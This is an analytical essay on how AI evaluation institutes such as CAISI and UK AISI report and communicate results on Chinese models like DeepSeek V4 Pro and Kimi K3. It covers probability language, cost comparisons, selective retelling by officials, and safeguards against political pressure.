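| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. |
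| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. |

The announcement put a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick above these results. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The results support part of this. The best American model did lead on nearly every test, and the security gaps were large. But CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, which is weak evidence about foreign AI in general. Not every American model led, either. In scores CAISI published ten weeks later with its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, V3.1 beat Opus 4 on graduate-level science and both mathematics competitions. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted the report's own disclaimer that including a model did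 not assert its "superiority over any other model on any specific task".

MeriTalk's article also shows how numbers can change in retelling. It reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American one. If the American model costs 35% less, a task that costs a dollar with DeepSeek costs 65 cents with the American model, so DeepSeek costs 54% more. The article also reported the 20% gap in software and cyber as a gap in solving tasks generally. CAISI could have made both mistakes less likely by giving the two underlying figures each time, as it did for jailbreaks. These figures matter most for the hijacking result, because "12 times more likely" could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%.

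### How others retold the Kimi K3 finding

UK AISI and CAISI put the word "preliminary" in the title of their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 and said it covered a small set of benchmarks. Shen reported that K3 trailed far behind its American rivals, and that this challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. TechInformed led with K3's completion of a simulated network attack. Both articles were accurate, but one would reassure a minister who read only the headline and the other would alarm them. An institute can reduce the risk of such one-sided impressions by putting both results in its own headline. UK AISI's one-line website summary mentioned only that K3 trailed the leading American models.

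Politicians can also quote results selectively. On 13 August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he twice quotes the finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but he never mentions that K3 was much worse at them than the American models.

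Khanna mainly criticized CAISI itself. Its new leader, Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked Lutnick to explain press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments.

CAISI's published work is consistent with the complaint about censorship. It reported censorship results for DeepSeek in September 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking that December, but its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain none. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves it some discretion. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the tests, ran them and held back the results, or ran out of time.

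The letter claims more than this evidence supports. It says that CAISI has reportedly "ceased publishing" the results, then calls this a "refusal to publish". It also says that Fall resigned, but later asks why the White House ousted him. CAISI could have prevented some of the speculation by including a sentence in each report saying whether it had tested for censorship and, if not, why.

### Objections to the DeepSeek V4 Pro report

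CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier depends partly on tests that outsiders can't run. CAISI weights domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. If that weighting applies to the nine benchmarks in its results table, the two unpublished ones, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, account for 30% of V4 Pro's score.

CAISI has good reason to use unpublished tests, since developers can't train on them, and it says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. But outsiders can't easily check the results. This is a bigger problem for PortBench, which CAISI built itself, than for ARC-AGI-2, because the ARC Prize Foundation made that test and could check the score. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but its GLM-5.2 report in July still gave only a brief one. However, PortBench carries only about a tenth of the weight, and V4 Pro also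 did poorly on a public cyber benchmark. Epoch AI's data also suggest that the model is about nine months behind. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for access to PortBench, but little reason to think it produced the lag.

The cost comparison in the same report has a different weakness, which is that it includes only one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

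CAISI's filter makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model of about V4 Pro's ability, and GPT-5.4 mini had a similar overall score. But price per token doesn't reliably predict the cost of a task. A task that takes 4,000 tokens at $9 per million costs 3.6 cents, while the same task on a model that uses 10,000 tokens at $4.50 per million costs 4.5 cents. The filter could therefore have removed an American model that was cheaper to use. Neither of the two models CAISI compared was cheaper for every type of token. GPT-5.4 mini cost 57% less than V4 Pro for new input, 29% more for output, and about five times as much for stored input.

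CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, although a buyer pays for failed attempts too. This probably made little difference here, because the two models had similar success rates on all seven benchmarks. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

The heading above the comparison says that V4 Pro costs less than "other models of similar capability", but CAISI had compared it with only one. The 2025 report made the same mistake in the opposite direction, with a heading that said DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", again based on one American model. Since one heading favoured DeepSeek and the other the United States, careless drafting is a more likely explanation than political pressure. CAISI could have avoided the problem with a heading such as "V4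 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks".

### What "probably" means

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which gives each probability term a numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has its own scale.

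| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

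The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An outcome with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An institute that uses either scale therefore needs to print the numbers.

Both systems also distinguish probability from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An unexamined coin and a coin tossed 10,000 times may both have an estimated 50% chance of landing heads, but the second estimate deserves much more confidence. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may take "high confidence" and "likely" together as a stronger claim than either makes alone. The IPCC allows the combination but requires its authors to base confidence on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well different lines of evidence agree.

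An AI institute could use the directive's numerical ranges, follow its practice of stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, and explain its confidence as the IPCC does. For K3, the exploit test and the network attack both indicated that the model was behind, but two tests are limited evidence, so they would justify moderate confidence.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report repeatedly uses "probably" without defining it. For example, it calls the model "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. In the report's own table, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on six of the eight benchmarks they shared, but by about two points or less on five of those six. The directive defines "probable" as 55–80%, which seems about right for such a narrow lead. But a reader might take the word to mean 90%, and the report doesn't say whether the doubt comes from chance, the choice of benchmarks,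 or rivals CAISI had not tested.

The report is also inconsistent about hijacking. The summary says GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI evaluated. The section on agent security calls it "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, without limiting the comparison to Chinese models or to those CAISI evaluated. The later claim is stronger and covers more models, but it rests on the same evidence. An editor could catch this by listing every probability word in the draft and checking that each claim has the same strength and scope wherever it appears.

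An institute can't always choose its own terms. Since President Trump's order on terminology, the American institute's mandate has referred to "adversary SI systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers typically use that term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a report that used the phrase for a Chinese coding model would overstate the model's ability. Authors who must follow the order can use the model's name wherever possible and define the official term in a note.

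### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers will use it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the Directive 203 scale in an online experiment with 924 people, published in 2019. Participants read statements containing the directive's terms and estimated the probabilities the author meant. One group saw only the words. A second could open a table of the ranges, and a third could see a range by moving the mouse over a term. A fourth read the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

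Participants' answers matched the directive 32% of the time with words alone and still only 66% of the time when the sentence included the numerical range. The separate table and the mouse-over note did not help much. This suggests that an appendix defining "probably" would do little for CAISI's readers.

In a 2014 study of 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the IPCC's terms. Readers tended to interpret the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Adding numbers to the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning. This matters for joint reports because officials may read them in translation.

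Admitting uncertainty may damage an institute's credibility less than officials might fear. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed 5,780 people facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some participants saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range such as "0.3% to 45%" should therefore reduce trust in an institute less than a vague warning that results may vary.

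These were members of the public rather than ministers, and none had to make a decision. In survey experiments published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser studied national security professionals, who are closer to an institute's intended readers. They gave the professionals descriptions of risky proposals, with the probabilities in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering more information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. An institute should give its readers numbers, and should have a second person challenge those numbers before publication.

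### A finding for Kimi K3 in three lengths

A minister may read one sentence, an adviser one paragraph, and another institute the full method. All three versions need to support the same conclusion. The following example uses the results published in July 2026, but its probability and confidence level are illustrative because the two institutes published neither.

**Headline**

> In preliminary tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models at cyberattacks, but it completed one of ten attacks on a weakly defended simulated network.

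**Paragraph**

> In July 2026, we gave Kimi K3 two cyber tests. It scored 32% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, against an average of 76% for the strongest American models. It completed one of ten attacks on a simulated company network with no active defenders, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The best closed model completed seven. We did not test most other cyber skills, or any subject outside cyber. Our tests probably (55–80%) understate what K3 can do. K3 is very likely (80–95%) weaker than the strongest American models at developing exploits. We have moderate confidence in that judgement, because both tests support it but we ran only two. We will revise it if tests on the downloaded weights produce much better results.

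**Technical note**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. We tested it before its weights were public, and its hosting limited the tests we could run. (The institutes would add the route, dates, settings and model version.) |
| Tests | ExploitBench, 41 tasks; "The Last Ones", ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens |
| Reference models | The strongest American models, by name, with system-level safeguards off |
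| Results and 95% intervals | Ran its own code on 0 of 41 ExploitBench tasks (0–8.6%). Completed the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts (0.3–44.5%), against 7 of 10 for the best closed model (34.8–93.3%). |
| Not tested | Other cyber skills, biology, hijacking, censorship, and versions with fine-tuning or without trained refusals |
| Likely bias in measured ability | Downwards: the token cap and limited access may have hidden some of K3's ability, and attackers can fine-tune the weights |
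| Likely bias in apparent threat | Upwards: the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate attack route |
| What would change the conclusion | With the weights, K3 runs its own code on at least five ExploitBench tasks, or completes at least five of ten new network attacks |
| Next review | Two weeks after the weights become available, or when Moonshot releases a successor |

The note separates two biases that could easily confuse an official. The tests may understate K3's skill and still overstate the danger to a well-defended company. A caveat that "results may be biased" would hide the fact that these biases run in opposite directions.

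The institute states its thresholds for changing the conclusion before the next test, when it doesn't yet know whether a revision would embarrass it.

### The same finding with overclaims

A press officer under pressure might turn these results into the following:

> Government tests prove that Chinese AI cannot match American AI at hacking. Kimi K3 is 44% less capable than US models and poses no threat to business. Users are safer with American AI.

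The table marks the problems.

| Overclaim | What the tests support |
|---|---|
| "prove" | Two preliminary tests agree |
| "Chinese AI" | One model from one Chinese company |
| "cannot match" | K3 did not match the strongest models with these tools and budgets |
| "44% less capable" | K3 scored 44 percentage points lower on one benchmark. Its score was 58% lower in relative terms, and neither figure measures capability in general. |
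| "US models" | The strongest American models. K3 was only about six points behind Opus 4.8, if scores from two different reports are comparable. |
| "no threat to business" | K3 completed an attack on a weakly defended network |
| "Users are safer" | The tests measured skill at attacking, and did not compare the risks to users |

The assessment supports only the claim that K3 can attack small, vulnerable networks if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. It would be as easy to overstate this as to understate it, for example by writing "A Chinese model that anyone can download can now break into company networks." Before publication, it is useful to ask one colleague to write the most reassuring headline the draft allows, and another to write the most alarming. If either headline is false, the draft needs a sentence that rules it out.

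### Protecting findings from pressure

Good wording helps little if a minister's office can rewrite it. The 2025 DeepSeek announcement mixed Lutnick's statement with the findings on one official page, so a reader could mistake his conclusions for the institute's. CAISI's pages on V4 Pro and K3 are better because they carry no political statement. A government could require the institute to publish first, under its own name, and ministers to comment elsewhere.

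Britain lets ministers see many official statistics no more than 24 hours before release, and the UK Statistics Authority can publicly rebuke a politician who misuses a figure. In 2017, its chair rebuked Boris Johnson over his claim about £350 million a week in payments to the European Union. An AI institute could commit to correcting anyone who misstates its findings, including its own minister.

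Joint publication also offers some protection, because neither government can change a shared text without the other noticing. But it doesn't make the finding independent if both institutes used the same code and access. Two governments may also share an interest in the result, as the United States and Britain do in showing that American models lead.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose such interests. CAISI has an obvious one, because the duties NIST lists for it include helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This interest doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but disclosing it in reports gives foreign readers less reason to suspect concealment. UK AISI could likewise disclose its voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI whenever it compares their models with Chinese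 ones.

**International practices.** Ten governments and bodies, including the EU, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, the group was founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Members met in San Diego in 2025 to look for common ground on evaluation methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the resulting list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. UK AISI reports that members completed their first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

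NAAIMES's guide to automated tests defines preregistration to include approving draft reports of the results before the institute starts setting up the model. This practice would be especially useful for politically sensitive findings. For K3, staff could have written three headlines in advance, for a model that was behind, level with or ahead of the leading American models, and agreed which scores would lead to each. Nobody could then have softened or sharpened the language after seeing which country's models scored higher.

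The guide also recommends that evaluators keep full logs, label each version of a test and record every setting they tried. These practices let another institute check a disputed finding, but they are voluntary. China is not a member of the network, so agreement among members may not persuade Chinese developers or officials.

**Dated corrections.** The web page for the K3 assessment is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" but does not describe what changed. Khanna sent his letter the next day, and a reader can't tell whether he relied on the old text or the new one. CAISI updated its DeepSeek announcement seven weeks after publication and its V4 Pro page after one day, again giving only a date. The changes may have been trivial, such as fixing a broken link. An institute can let readers see what changed by numbering each version, keeping old ones online and listing every change with its reason.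 If a correction alters a conclusion, the institute should put it at the top of the page and send it to everyone who received the original.

**Access to private tests.** A held-out test loses its value if the institute publishes it, but outsiders can't check a test they can't see. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and for the developer. The public might get a description of PortBench with a few invented examples, while a partner institute could read the real tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

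Some newer systems let two parties run a test together without showing each other their material. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" evaluation of one of its Gemini models, run inside a protected cloud environment so that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. Cryptographic checks let both sides confirm this. The private prompts came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such evaluations. NIST's *Announcement* says that CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined to research secure evaluations.

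A Chinese developer might accept a test like this more readily than a request for its weights, but it would still have to cooperate. Outside checks can be simpler for open-weight models. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which outsiders submit models for testing on data they can't see. Its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet settle a dispute about PortBench. CAISI could run PortBench in the same way. A university could then submit DeepSeek V4 Pro with the university's own settings and compare the score with CAISI's 44%.

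A matching score would show that CAISI had run the test correctly, but not that the tasks were fair. So a few trusted checkers would also need to read a random sample of the tasks, confirm that each has a working solution, and look for any that favour one company's models. They should be free to publish their conclusions without revealing the tasks, even if they conclude that the institute was wrong.
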